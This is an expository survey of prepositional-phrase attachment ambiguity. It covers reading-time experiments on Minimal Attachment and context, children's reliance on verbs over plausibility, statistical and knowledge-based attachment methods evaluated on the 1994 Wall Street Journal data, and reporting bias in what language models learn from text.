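The two studies disagree because their sentences lead readers to expect different things. *Another Context Effect in Sentence Processing* (Spivey-Knowlton, 1992) examined eight sentence pairs from each study. When attached to the verb, the prepositional phrase named an instrument in six of the eight pairs from 1983, but in only one of the eight from 1988. "Blew open the safe with" strongly suggests an instrument, so Minimal Attachment and knowledge of events make the same prediction for most of the 1983 sentences. The predictions differed for Taraban and McClelland's sentences, and readers favored the reading that matched the expected event.

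It is hard to see why sentences with noun attachments would be read faster if readers always tried the verb first, since every noun attachment would then require a revision. This problem seems to remain even if key presses are too slow to reveal a first attachment that readers quickly abandon, as a defender of Minimal Attachment could argue.

In their second experiment, Taraban and McClelland tested what makes an unexpected phrase slow to read. After "The janitor cleaned the storage area with the", most people expect something like "broom". "Solvent" is a less typical thing to clean with, but it is still an instrument. "Manager" changes the role to companion but keeps the phrase attached to the verb, and "odor" changes both the role and the attachment. An unexpected noun in the expected role slowed readers slightly, and an unexpected role slowed them much more. Changing the attachment as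 well did not slow them further. If building the more complex tree itself took extra time, that last change should have added to the delay.

The dispute continues. Li and Kim (2026) ran a self-paced reading experiment with sentences such as "the teacher recorded a student with a microphone", and replaced "student" with "classroom" to test whether it mattered that the object was animate. When later words showed that "with a microphone" belonged to the noun, readers slowed down equally in both versions. They concluded that readers attach the phrase to the verb by default, as Minimal Attachment says, and suggested that animacy matters mainly for a verb's core roles, such as who did what to whom.

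Their result shows a limit on one cue. It is weaker evidence for a structural default, because the microphone in "recorded a student with a microphone" is easily read as an instrument, like the burglar's dynamite. A constraint-based account would also predict verb attachment here, without having to assume that a student and a classroom differ much in how likely they are to have a microphone.

### Two safes, or a safe and a jewelry box

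The 1983 and 1988 experiments presented sentences on their own. Altmann argued that this favors verb attachment because of how people use "the", not because of syntactic structure. A speaker who says "the safe" assumes the listener can tell which safe is meant. If there are two, "the safe with the diamonds" picks one out. If no one has mentioned any safes, a reader has no reason to imagine a second one, and so no reason to expect a description that tells the two apart.

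Altmann and the linguist Mark Steedman tested the effect of such situational knowledge with short stories about a burglar who carries dynamite into a house. In one version he finds two safes, and in the other "a safe and a jewelry box". In both versions, one of the two contains diamonds. The story then continues with either the dynamite sentence or the diamonds sentence.

The story with two safes changed the reading time of the diamonds sentence by 230 milliseconds. After that story, people read the diamonds sentence 348 milliseconds faster than the dynamite sentence, the reverse of what Minimal Attachment predicts. The story had no reliable effect on the dynamite sentence (78 milliseconds). Altmann thought this was because a phrase that tells how someone did something is most natural when the listener already knows that it happened, and neither story had mentioned blowing anything open.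 In a second experiment, where readers knew about the explosion in advance, the number of safes affected the reading times of both sentences, by 113 milliseconds for the diamonds sentence and 358 for the dynamite sentence.

Altmann and Steedman (1988), in *Interaction with context during human sentence processing*, argued that readers interpret a sentence more or less word by word and can use these partial interpretations to choose between structures. Clifton and Ferreira (1989), in *Ambiguity in context*, defended the garden-path theory, which they said explained a wide range of data that other theories did not. Steedman and Altmann (1989), in a reply also titled *Ambiguity in context*, called their own position "weak interaction". On this view, grammar independently supplies the alternative structures and context selects among them as soon as they arise, with no built-in preference for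 the simpler one.

Spivey-Knowlton suspected that the effect extended beyond noun phrases like "the safe". Readers of a story about a burglar and two safes wonder which one he will blow open, so they may expect to find out in the next sentence. If so, a story with two similar events should make them expect a phrase that distinguishes the events, which would favor verb attachment. In one of the stories he gave 24 students, a boy on the subway nearly hits someone with a whip and then pretends either to hit or to threaten someone else with a baseball bat. The next sentence began "That kid hit the girl with a whip" or "That kid hit the girl with a wart".

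With the 1983 sentences, people read verb attachments significantly faster than noun attachments after a story with two hitting events, but not after a story with one. They showed no such effect with Taraban and McClelland's sentences. Spivey-Knowlton later suggested that readers may more readily distinguish two events by their instruments than by place, manner or time. The difference between the two sets is tentative because each had only eight sentence pairs. It was reliable across participants (p = 0.02) but fell short of the usual threshold across sentences (p = 0.07).

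The choice between "the" and "a" gives another test of Altmann and Steedman's theory. "A safe" does not imply that the listener can identify the safe, so the theory predicts no preference for verb attachment after it. In preliminary work with Julie Sedivy, Spivey-Knowlton found that Altmann and Steedman's sentences still showed this preference with "a", although it was smaller than with "the". The finished study, Spivey-Knowlton and Sedivy (1995), found that the type of verb also affected the preference. Action verbs favored verb attachment, while perception and mental-state verbs favored noun attachment when the object was indefinite.

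### Measuring how well a noun fits

To find out how much plausibility matters compared with these other influences, researchers need to measure it. The most detailed attempt concerns a different kind of temporary ambiguity. In "The crook arrested by the detective was guilty", a reader who has reached "arrested" may think that the crook arrested somebody. "Arrested by the detective" is actually a reduced relative clause, so called because it leaves out "who was".

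Ferreira and Clifton had studied the same ambiguity in 1986 with pairs like "The witness examined by the lawyer" and "The evidence examined by the lawyer". Evidence cannot examine anything, yet readers of both versions slowed down equally at "by the lawyer". They spent longer on "examined" after "evidence", so they had apparently noticed the mismatch, but they did not seem to use it to choose the right structure. Trueswell and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1994 with nouns and verbs that pointed more strongly to one structure, and this time inanimate nouns reduced the difficulty.

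McRae and colleagues saw another problem with such pairs, because the requirement that an examiner be alive could be a selectional restriction, which is part of knowing the language. They therefore compared animate nouns, such as "cop" and "crook", which differ only in what people know about cops and crooks. Thirty-six people rated from 1 to 7 how common it is for a cop, a crook and so on to arrest someone, or to be arrested. McRae and colleagues chose 40 of 96 verbs, keeping those whose paired nouns differed sharply. "Cop" nouns averaged 6.3 as the doer of the action and 2.5 as the person acted on, while "crook" nouns averaged 2.0 and 6.0.

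Another 120 students completed fragments of the sentences. When the fragment ended at the verb, they treated the noun as the person acted on in 22.4% of completions for "crook" nouns and 1.0% for "cop" nouns. When the fragment ended in "by", the average across both kinds of noun was 74%. The type of noun still made a difference, since a phrase with "by" can also give a place or a time.

Other participants then read the full sentences two words at a time. The figures below show how many more milliseconds they spent on each pair of words than when the sentence included "who was", which removes the ambiguity.

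| Words on the screen | After "The cop" | After "The crook" |
|---|---:|---:|
| arrested by | 24 | 61 |
| the detective | 44 | 32 |
| was guilty | 49 | −1 |

At first sight the top row looks wrong for a constraint-based account, because readers had more trouble at "arrested by" when the noun fitted the correct structure. McRae and colleagues explained this with a computer model in which the two structures compete. At the verb, the model combines three kinds of evidence for the relative clause, each as a number between 0 and 1. In a corpus, only 8% of sentences with this kind of opening turned out to contain a reduced relative. The ratings for "crook" nouns give 5.0/(5.0 + 1.0), or 0.83, after shifting the scale to start at zero. The verb forms themselves contribute 0.67, a measure of how often they serve as participles rather than past tenses. McRae and colleagues chose the weights that best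 reproduced the completions, which gives:

Support for the relative clause = 0.51 × 0.08 + 0.37 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.67 ≈ 0.43

For "cop" nouns the ratings contribute 0.22 instead of 0.83, and the total falls to 0.20. In the reading task, "by" is also visible. It supports the relative clause at 0.8 and gets a quarter of the weight, which raises the totals to about 0.52 for the other nouns and 0.35 for "cop" nouns. The model then runs through repeated cycles in which support for the stronger structure grows relative to the weaker one. For the other nouns, the start of 0.52 is almost a tie, so it takes many cycles to resolve and readers slow down immediately. By "was guilty", they have the right structure and no further difficulty. With "cop" nouns the model settles quickly on the wrong structure, and most of the slowdown comes later.

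McRae and colleagues also built a garden-path version of the model, in which only the general preference for main clauses operates at first and the other evidence arrives one screen later. Its predictions were much further from the reading times than the original's, with an average error of 19.4 on the model's scale against 4.6. A version with a delay of only about 10 to 25 milliseconds did nearly as well as the original, with an error of 5.3. When the researchers let the weights vary freely, the two versions were practically tied (2.8 and 2.6). The reading times therefore rule out a long delay but not a very short one. McRae and colleagues preferred the version without a delay because the short-delay version, with its new weights, no longer fitted the completions. It predicted relative clauses at least 55% of the time for "crook" nouns, whereas people had produced them 22.4% of the time.

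### Children know what is plausible but use it less

Children rely on some of these influences more than others. Snedeker and Trueswell (2004) had children and adults use toys to act out instructions such as "You can tickle the frog with the feather", in which the feather could be the instrument or something the frog has. Verbs like "tickle" usually come with an instrument, while others more often come with a description of the object. Both children and adults relied on this difference, but children made little use of the number of frogs in front of them, which adults do use.

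Children may have ignored the number of frogs only because it is an unreliable guide to what speakers mean. Yacovone, Shafto and colleagues (2021), in *Word vs. World Knowledge*, therefore tested whether children use plausibility, which should be a better guide. They first checked that children had the relevant knowledge by asking questions such as what they could use to brush a toy elephant. Twenty children of about five chose the sensible object out of three 83% of the time, and twenty adults did so 93% of the time.

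The main experiment tested 72 children, aged four and a half to six, and 72 adults on 18 verbs, each paired with a plausible and an implausible instrument. For example, "You can poke the tiger with the stick" became "You can poke the tiger with the bathing suit". Each scene had a toy tiger holding a miniature version of the object and a full-sized one beside it, so that both attachments were possible. For adults, a plausible instrument multiplied the odds of using it by about 22, and an instrument verb multiplied them by about 17. For children, the figures were about 9 for plausibility and 91 for the verb. The estimate of 91 is very imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 15 to 543), but children relied significantly more on the verb than on plausibility.

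Kidd, Stewart and Serratrice (2011) found a similar contrast with "Cut the cake with the candle". Adults took the candle to be part of the cake about 60% of the time, whereas five-year-olds tended to try cutting with it. The experiment included two cakes, so adults may have chosen their reading partly because the instruction needed to specify which one. Yacovone and colleagues removed this alternative explanation by including only one possible animal.

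One explanation for the difference is that children are slower to recognize the words and work out a possible meaning, which a listener has to do before judging whether that meaning is plausible. In an exploratory analysis, Yacovone and colleagues found that plausibility affected where children looked only in the longer sentences, and only more than a second after the start of the final noun. This fits the explanation, but they had not designed the experiment to test it.

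The adults did not always put plausibility first either. With instrument verbs, they used the implausible object as the instrument 75% of the time, for example by poking the tiger with the bathing suit. They also relied more on the verb in the first three trials and more on plausibility in the last three, perhaps because each person heard only plausible or only implausible instruments and learned what to expect.

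The verb can have even more influence in reading. Garnsey and colleagues (1997) used sentences in which the noun after the verb could be its object or the subject of a new clause, as in "The crooked politician denied the accusation would change things". Yacovone and colleagues report that readers slowed down at the start of the new clause when the verb usually took an object, even if the noun was an implausible object, but not when the verb usually took a clause, even if the noun was a plausible object. According to McRae and colleagues, plausibility had rapid effects when the verb took objects and clauses about equally often.

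### What a model would have to reproduce

A language model that always chose the most plausible reading would not behave like these readers and listeners. To match them, it would have to usually interpret "poke the tiger with the bathing suit" as an instruction to use the bathing suit, but choose the instrument reading much less often after a verb that seldom takes an instrument. It would also have to favor noun attachment more when a story contains two safes, even though the facts about dynamite and diamonds are the same.

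The completions that McRae and colleagues collected are a convenient benchmark because a language model can do the same task. About a fifth of its continuations of "The crook arrested" should treat the crook as the person arrested, and almost none of its continuations of "The cop arrested" should treat the cop that way. A model with figures of 90% and 60% would rank the two nouns correctly but give far too little weight to the general preference for main clauses. Researchers can also compare the model's word-by-word probabilities with reading times, to check that "was guilty" is surprising in the sentence about the cop but not in the one about the crook.

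The children knew which tools were sensible but relied mainly on the verb when interpreting sentences, so a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of attachment. A model might likewise answer correctly that people do not poke things with bathing suits and still group the words as if they did. Checking for this requires testing the same model on both knowledge and attachment, using the same nouns and verbs.

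## Word statistics as a substitute for knowledge

Verbs like "tickle" usually come with an instrument, and both children and adults rely on this when they decide where a phrase attaches. A program can learn such patterns by counting. If "into" often follows "sent" and its object in newspapers but hardly ever begins a description of soldiers, the program can attach "into Afghanistan" to "sent" without storing facts about armies or countries. The journalists knew those facts, and their wording reflects them. The strength of the tie between two words in a corpus is called lexical association. Since about 1990, researchers have tested how far it can replace world knowledge.

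### Which words go with which prepositions

Hindle and Rooth (1993), in *Structural Ambiguity and Lexical Relations*, took their counts from 13 million words of Associated Press news. The task was circular because they had to know whether "into" attached to "send" or "soldier" before they could count it with either word, and in 223,666 cases the preposition could go with either the verb or its object.

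Hindle and Rooth therefore started with the clear cases. If the object is a pronoun, as in "sent them into battle", the phrase almost certainly goes with the verb. If the noun comes before the verb, as in "The changes in export regulations are radical", the phrase goes with the noun. They used counts from these cases to decide the ambiguous ones in which one attachment was more than four times as probable as the other. They then added those decisions to the counts and used the new counts to decide further cases. When this produced no new decisions, they split each remaining case, giving half a count to the verb and half to the noun.

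Their score for a new sentence compares the two attachments:

Score = log2 [ P(preposition | verb) × P(no PP | noun) / P(preposition | noun) ]

The numerator, which represents verb attachment, includes the probability that the noun has no prepositional phrase of its own, because such a phrase would come between the noun and "into". The denominator, which represents noun attachment, needs no matching term for the verb, because the verb may or may not have another phrase later in the sentence.

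Hindle and Rooth's example is "Moscow sent more than 100,000 soldiers into Afghanistan". The counts give:

- P(into | send) = 86 / 1,742.5 ≈ 0.049
- P(no PP | soldier) = 1,182 / 1,478 ≈ 0.800
- P(into | soldier) = 1 / 1,478 ≈ 0.0007

The score is log2(0.049 × 0.800 / 0.0007) = log2(56), or about 5.81. A positive score favors verb attachment, a negative one favors noun attachment, and each additional point doubles the odds of verb attachment. Here the odds are 56 to 1 that "into Afghanistan" modifies "sent" rather than "soldiers".

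Without the single case of "soldier" with "into", the formula would divide by zero. To avoid this problem, Hindle and Rooth added 1 to each noun's total and added the average rate for all nouns to its count with the preposition. They did the same for verbs. A noun that never occurred in the corpus then gets the average rate for all nouns, while the rates for common nouns hardly change. The adjusted score for the soldiers is 5.87, and nearly all of the difference from 5.81 comes from rounding in the figures above.

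On 880 test cases from the same news stories, the method chose the right attachment 79.7% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the noun. Hindle and Rooth also tried the task themselves, looking only at the verb, the noun and the preposition, and were right 88% and 85% of the time. The method was more accurate when its score was larger. It was right in 89% of the 621 cases where the odds were more than 4 to 1, and in 99% of the 103 cases with the most extreme scores.

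The method got 92% right when the phrase filled a slot that a noun provides, as "from" does after "withdrawal", but only 64% when the phrase added a time, place or manner to the action. The first kind of case depends less on world knowledge, because it is largely a fact about English that "withdrawal" takes "from". Whether a phrase gives the time of an action or describes an object depends more on the noun after the preposition. The score leaves that noun out, so the method must give the same answer for "ate the pizza with forks" and "ate the pizza with anchovies".

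### Adding the fourth word

*A Maximum Entropy Model for Prepositional Phrase Attachment* (Ratnaparkhi, Reynar and Roukos, 1994) included the noun after the preposition. It reduced each case to four head words, the main words of its phrases. "Imposed a gradual ban on virtually all uses of asbestos" becomes "imposed, ban, on, uses", and the task is to say whether "on" attaches to "imposed" or to "ban". The cases came from Wall Street Journal articles whose syntax trees annotators had drawn by hand, so each had a recorded answer. The 20,801 training cases and 3,097 test cases became the standard data for the problem.

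About 95% of the test cases had a combination of four words that never occurred in training. In 1995, Collins and Brooks borrowed a solution from speech recognition in *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*. Their program first looks for a match on all four words and "backs off" to shorter combinations when there is none.

For example, the head words of "She repaired the watch with the small dial" are "repair", "watch", "with" and "dial". The counts below are invented for illustration.

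1. The program looks for all four words together. If they occurred in training, it calculates the proportion of those cases that had noun attachment. Suppose they never did.
2. It drops one word at a time but always keeps the preposition. This leaves "repair, watch, with", "repair, with, dial" and "watch, with, dial". The program would add up the counts for the three combinations, but suppose they are all zero.
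3. It tries pairs, again keeping the preposition. Suppose "repair, with" occurred 5 times, once with noun attachment; "watch, with" occurred 4 times, 3 of them with noun attachment; and "with, dial" occurred 3 times, always with noun attachment. The estimated probability of noun attachment is (1 + 3 + 3) / (5 + 4 + 3) = 7/12, or 0.58. That is at least 0.5, so the program attaches the phrase to "watch" and stops.
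4. If it had found no pairs, it would have used the overall proportion for "with".
5. If "with" had never occurred either, it would have chosen noun attachment.

The program also moves to the next step if there is a tie at step 1 or 2. For "She repaired the watch with the small screwdriver", suppose "with, screwdriver" occurred 3 times, always attached to the verb. The estimate falls to 4/12, or 0.33, so the program attaches the phrase to "repaired".

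Both answers are right, but step 3 doesn't connect watches with dials. The program has learned only that "with" phrases about dials tend to describe nouns. The combination "watch, with, dial" in step 2 would have come closer to the relevant fact. The four words also omit "small" and "new", so the program must treat "with a new dial" the same way as "with the small dial", even though the new dial is a spare part.

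In the actual test, accuracy fell as the matches became shorter:

| Longest match found | Test cases | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four words | 242 | 92.6% |
| Three words | 977 | 87.8% |
| Two words | 1,739 | 82.4% |
| Preposition only | 136 | 72.8% |
| None | 3 | 100% |
| All cases | 3,097 | 84.5% |

Collins and Brooks got these figures after reducing verbs to their base forms and replacing names and numbers with general labels. Without these changes, overall accuracy was 84.1%.

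They were surprised to find that rare combinations were valuable. When they ignored every combination that occurred fewer than five times, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.6%. Such small counts are notoriously unreliable in speech recognition. One possible reason for the difference is that a single sentence can be good evidence for a fact about the world. For example, a sentence about a watch with a dial is good evidence that watches can have dials.

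### From words to kinds of things

An example of "buy books for children" in a program's training data helps little with "buy magazines for children" unless the program has information that books and magazines are similar. In 1997, Stetina and Nagao's *Corpus Based PP Attachment Ambiguity Resolution with a Semantic Dictionary* drew such similarities from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses under more general ones. A company, for example, is a kind of organization, which is a kind of social group.

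They built a decision tree for each preposition. The tree begins with the broadest classes in WordNet and sorts the training cases by the class of the verb, the object or the final noun, whichever best separates verb attachments from noun attachments. It then uses narrower classes, and stops dividing a group once more than 77% of its cases have the same attachment. The program classifies a new case by following the branches that match its words. This is close to the selectional restrictions of Katz and Fodor, except that the program learns from examples which classes matter.

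The method scored 88.1% on the 1994 test data, and 90.8% on the cases whose words were all in WordNet. Many words have several senses, so the program has to choose one before it can use the classes. Stetina and Nagao had it choose senses by comparing each case with similar training cases. In a check of 500 words, it chose acceptable senses for about 72%.

When they instead gave every test word its most common sense, attachment accuracy dropped to 76.5%, below what back-off achieves without classes. They explained that the program had made the same sense errors in the training and test cases, so the errors did little harm. Some of the gain over back-off may therefore come from matching test cases to training cases consistently, rather than from correct knowledge of what kinds of things the words name.

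### What the gaps measure

These are the main results on the Wall Street Journal data:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Always choose noun attachment | 59.0% |
| Choose the commoner attachment for each preposition | 72.2% |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, words only | 77.7% |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, words and automatic classes | 81.6% |
| Collins and Brooks, backed-off counts | 84.5% |
| Stetina and Nagao, WordNet classes | 88.1% |
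| People shown the four head words | 88.2% |
| People shown the whole sentence | 93.2% |

Using the preposition alone raises accuracy from 59.0% to 72.2%. The gain comes from prepositions that attach to the verb more often than to the noun, and learning which ones do takes no knowledge of the world. "Of" adds nothing to the gain, because it almost always attaches to the noun and the first method already gets those cases right. But these easy cases make up about 30% of the test data, which raises the overall scores. When Nakashole and Mitchell (2015), in *A Knowledge-Intensive Model for Prepositional Phrase Attachment*, removed the "of" cases, the accuracy of back-off fell from 84.1% to 77.8%, so the overall score overstates how well it handles the harder cases.

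Back-off scores 12 points higher than the best guess for each preposition because it also uses the other three words. The gain reflects both facts about English, such as "withdrawal" being followed by "from", and facts about things, such as watches having dials, and the counts don't separate the two.

People who see only the four words have the same information as the program, so the difference between its 84.5% and their 88.2% is a rough estimate of how much useful knowledge the counts lack. It is rough because the human figures are averages for three expert annotators on 300 of the test cases, and chance could move an average from so small a sample by a few points. For the same reason, Stetina and Nagao's score of 88.1% is not enough to conclude that their program matched people. The model that Ratnaparkhi and colleagues built can be compared with the experts directly, because it was tested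 on the same 300 cases. It scored 78.0%, about 10 points below them.

The experts gained another 5 points when they saw the rest of the sentence. One of the published examples is "risk, conflict, over, plan". "A conflict over a plan" is a natural phrase, but the recorded answer is verb attachment, so someone was presumably risking conflict for a plan. Stetina and Nagao reasoned that people already use their world knowledge when they see four words, so their remaining errors must come from missing context. That seems right for many cases, although people may also use the context to work out which piece of knowledge is relevant.

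Some of the last 7 points are not human mistakes. Given the whole sentence, all three experts agreed on 274 of the 300 cases, and the answer key matched them in 95.7% of those. In the other 12 or so, the key disagreed with all three experts. Hindle and Rooth also found more than a tenth of their own test sentences problematic. In "We have not signed a settlement agreement with them", for example, "with them" can attach to "signed" or to "agreement", but both readings describe the same situation because the people we sign with are also the other party to the agreement.

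The human score also depends on the readers and the text. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues gave three people without annotation experience the head words of 200 cases from IBM computer manuals. The three people averaged 77.3%, while the model scored 83.5%. A reader who doesn't know how a computer manual describes files and commands has less relevant knowledge, and the model was trained on 8,264 cases from such manuals.

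### Adding facts directly

Counts of attachments have an obvious limitation, since they cover only what the annotated text happens to mention. Several researchers therefore gave their programs collections of facts. Nakashole and Mitchell used the pair "Alice caught the butterfly with the spots" and "Alice caught the butterfly with the net". Their program checks several kinds of information about each case:

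- **Facts about pairs of things.** They extracted subject-verb-object statements, such as "butterfly has spots" and "net caught butterfly", from 500 million web pages. A statement counted if it occurred at least three times. The first favors noun attachment and the second verb attachment.
- **Roles.** VerbNet, a database of verbs, has example sentences that show which nouns can be the instrument of "catch".
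- **Categories.** Knowing that a butterfly is an animal lets the program apply what it has learned about other animals.
- **Meanings of prepositions.** "With" can mean "has" or "contains", so a statement that butterflies have spots fits one of its senses.

The program also uses the word combinations from back-off and, where available, the noun before the verb. Each piece of information is either present or absent and has a learned weight for or against verb attachment. Nakashole and Mitchell set the weights using the 1994 training data and 100,000 Wikipedia cases without recorded answers. The program estimated the answers for the Wikipedia cases, adjusted its weights to fit them, and repeated the process.

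| Source of test cases | Number | Backed-off counts | With added knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wall Street Journal | 3,097 | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| New York Times | 293 | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Wikipedia | 381 | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The additions hardly helped on the Wall Street Journal, where the training cases came from the same newspaper. They helped more on other text, particularly Wikipedia, where the Journal's word combinations are a poorer guide. We would expect this if facts about butterflies and nets hold in any text. However, the stored facts may not explain all of the improvement, because the program had also trained on unlabeled Wikipedia cases, and the New York Times and Wikipedia tests included the preceding noun, which the Journal data lacked. The gain on the New York Times was also only about ten sentences.

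The facts came mostly from counting words. "Net caught butterfly" entered the collection because enough web pages contained those words in that arrangement. The method extends word statistics to a much larger body of text and to other sentence patterns. It shares one weakness of earlier word statistics, which is that people seldom write down what everyone knows (reporting bias).

ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, avoids some of this because many of its entries were typed in by people specifically to record such knowledge. *Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge* (Xin, Lieberman and Chin, 2021) describes PatchComm, a program that connects ConceptNet to an existing parser. The parser normally attaches a prepositional phrase to the verb. When it reaches an ambiguous phrase, PatchComm looks up the noun in that phrase together with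 each word the phrase could modify, and picks the pair with the strongest link.

For "John is playing the guitar with one string", ConceptNet has an entry that a guitar has strings, with a weight of 2.83, and nothing that links "string" to "play", so PatchComm attaches "with one string" to "guitar". For "with one finger", PatchComm finds only a link between "finger" and "play". The link's weight of 1.0 shows only that the entry exists, but that is enough for PatchComm to attach the phrase to the verb. Both decisions are correct, and a person can see the reason for each.

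But many pairs have no entry. ConceptNet recorded that a guitar is a string instrument, but had no entry connecting "string" with "string instrument". To fill these gaps, Xin and colleagues used a neural network that predicts links between any two concepts. It attached both the string and the finger correctly, but on poor grounds. Its best link between "finger" and "play" was "symbol of", and "guitar" scored only 0.012 higher than "play" on the network's scale as the match for "string".

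PatchComm correctly attached 22 of 48 "with" phrases (45.8%), each of which had two or three possible attachments. Random guessing would get about 19 right (39.2%). The test is too small to establish a benefit. Earlier researchers reported 88.7% accuracy for the best system on the full dataset, which includes other prepositions.

PatchComm also ignores the preposition when it compares links. A strong link shows that two things are related, but the correct attachment depends on how they are related. The link between watches and dials favors noun attachment for the small dial, but it would wrongly favor noun attachment for the new dial too.

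Knowledge can also enter a neural network through word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and place similar words close together. Blackmore and Stone list a 2017 system by Dasigi and colleagues as both embedding-based and knowledge-based.

### Who finds the two candidates?

All the results on the 1994 data rely on information that a parser does not have. The test supplies the verb, the object, the preposition and the final noun, along with the fact that the phrase attaches to either the verb or the object. Atterer and Schütze objected in *Prepositional Phrase Attachment without Oracles* (2007) that this information comes from the hand-drawn trees. In practice, a program receives a string of words and must detect the ambiguity itself.

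To measure the difference, they ran an ordinary parser on the 3,097 full sentences from which the test cases were taken. It produced the right attachment in 80.0% of them. In 152 sentences it failed to recognize the ambiguity, for example because it had not identified the prepositional phrase correctly. In the other 2,945, it was right 84.1% of the time. So about a quarter of the parser's 619 errors came from missing the ambiguity, and the rest came from choosing the wrong attachment.

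Atterer and Schütze also compared the parser with back-off and two later methods designed for attachment, the best of which had scored 85.9% on the standard test without outside resources. In the sentences where the parser recognized the ambiguity, all three methods scored slightly higher than the parser, but the differences were not significant. Atterer and Schütze thought such methods could probably still improve a parser.

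The final noun, which distinguishes the forks example from the anchovies example, was hard to use in full sentences. Atterer and Schütze first tested the parser on artificial sentences such as "They join board as director". When they gave it information about the most frequent final nouns, its accuracy when it recognized the ambiguity rose from 83.6% to 84.1%. In the real sentences, the parser had to find that noun itself, and it often picked the wrong one. With this unreliable information added, it recognized the ambiguity in only 2,652 sentences, and its overall accuracy fell from 80.0% to 72.0%. So a program may have useful statistics about a word and still fail to apply them because it has misread another part of the sentence.

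Parsers could do much worse on difficult prepositions than their averages over all prepositions suggest. Nakashole and Mitchell tested the 2014 version of the widely used Stanford parser on short sentences made from their New York Times cases. It did well on "of", but its precision was as low as 50% for prepositions such as "on", which attach to verbs and nouns about equally often. Google's view in 2016 was that avoiding such errors in SyntaxNet required real-world knowledge. That explanation fits the cases where a parser made the wrong choice better than those where it failed to find a choice, and even some of the wrong choices may have had more to do with missing context.

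Newer systems start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so they have far more word statistics than the 20,801 cases of 1994 provided. Their overall parsing scores don't show how well they handle this ambiguity. Blackmore and Stone noted in 2025 that no one had specifically evaluated current performance on prepositional-phrase attachment, and they used a large language model's probabilities instead of a parser.

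A related test in Arabic gives some idea of what such pretraining can do. Damom, Shormani and colleagues (*A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution*, 2026) further trained AraBERT, an Arabic language model, to choose between two structures for ambiguous noun phrases. It chose correctly in 96.9% of test cases, while always choosing high attachment would be right in about 73% of the full dataset. The model identified 99.7% of the high attachments but only 89.3% of the low ones, so most of its errors were on the rarer structure. The task supplied both candidate structures, as the 1994 test did, so Atterer and Schütze's objection applies here too.

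## What language models learn about the world from text

A language model reads billions of words during training, so it has far more evidence about watches, dials and screwdrivers than a parser trained on 20,801 newspaper cases. For this evidence to help with attachment, the text must contain the relevant facts in some form, the model must learn them during training, and it must apply them when it interprets a sentence. If a model attaches "with the small dial" to "repaired" instead of to "watch", any of these three conditions may have failed. Researchers can study the first two with unambiguous sentences, for example by checking whether a model gives "The watch has a dial" a higher probability than "The dial has a watch", but they need ambiguous sentences to test the third.

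### Why predicting words teaches facts

Training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the words that actually come next, and facts about events help with that. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, give the example "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", which people expect to continue with "hair" rather than "car". Suppose a model has learned only which nouns tend to follow "filthy", and gives "hair" a probability of 0.05. A second model has also picked up what people do with shampoo, and gives it 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The usual penalty for each word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability:

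Surprisal = −log2 P(word | preceding words)

The first model's penalty is 4.3 bits and the second's is 1 bit. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average penalty over all the training text, so training favors any information about washing, shampoo and hair that makes such words easier to predict.

A language model can estimate how likely a sentence is without having read it. If "bat" and "stick" occur in similar contexts, text about sticks breaking also affects the probability the model assigns to a bat breaking. Kauf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Elman and McRae in which even a small network, trained to predict words in a curated set of sentences, learned about certain events.

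### What people leave out

People do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen, which is a weakness of this method. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), called this discrepancy reporting bias. They took counts from about a trillion words of web text and from KNEXT, a program that extracts general statements from sentences. KNEXT had extracted nearly a million instances of the statement that people may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the same statement about spleens. In the web text, "murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed", and "was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time".

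Their figures for crashes allow a direct comparison with the world. The last column divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text isn't limited to one year or country, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. A plane crash gets roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash. A program that estimated frequency from mentions would rank plane crashes as more common than motorcycle crashes.

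Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for the bias. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary but no more. People say "a blue pencil" more readily than "a yellow pencil", and they don't add "He died" after reporting that a suicide bomber blew himself up. The second is that people prefer to write about what interests them. The second reason can work against the first, since writers mention brown hair, which is common, but not a scratch on someone's arm, which is less common but trivial. Some facts are so basic that hardly anyone states them, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

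People who learn from language face the same problem. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colors matched the inadequate information in sighted people's language. But blind people learn many other visual concepts successfully, so gaps in language do not generally prevent learning.

Reporting bias may also do less harm to the interpretation of sentences than to the collection of facts. A reader wants to know what the writer meant, which depends on what writers choose to mention as well as on what happens:

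P(meaning | words) ∝ P(writer wants to convey the meaning) × P(words | meaning)

In "The doctor examined the man with one leg", "with one leg" is a useful description of the man because few men have only one leg. To interpret this sentence, a model that has learned how often people write about one-legged men has a better starting point than a model with accurate medical statistics. This bias toward what people write about is more damaging when the right attachment depends on a fact that writers take for granted, such as which of two things fits inside the other.

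### Can a model learn what nobody says?

Walid Saba, whose briefcase example came up earlier, has argued that the omissions make learning from text hopeless, most fully in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (The Gradient, 2021). He says speakers save effort by leaving out whatever they can assume the listener knows, so every sentence is a compressed version of a thought. To understand it, the listener has to restore the missing text. He argues that machine learning is a form of compression because it works by finding redundancy in data. Since understanding requires the opposite, he concludes that machine learning and understanding are incompatible.

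The last step does not follow, because a program needs the same regularities to compress a text as to decompress it. A program that predicts text well can compress it by using about as many bits for each word as the word's surprisal. The receiver then runs the same predictor to restore the text.

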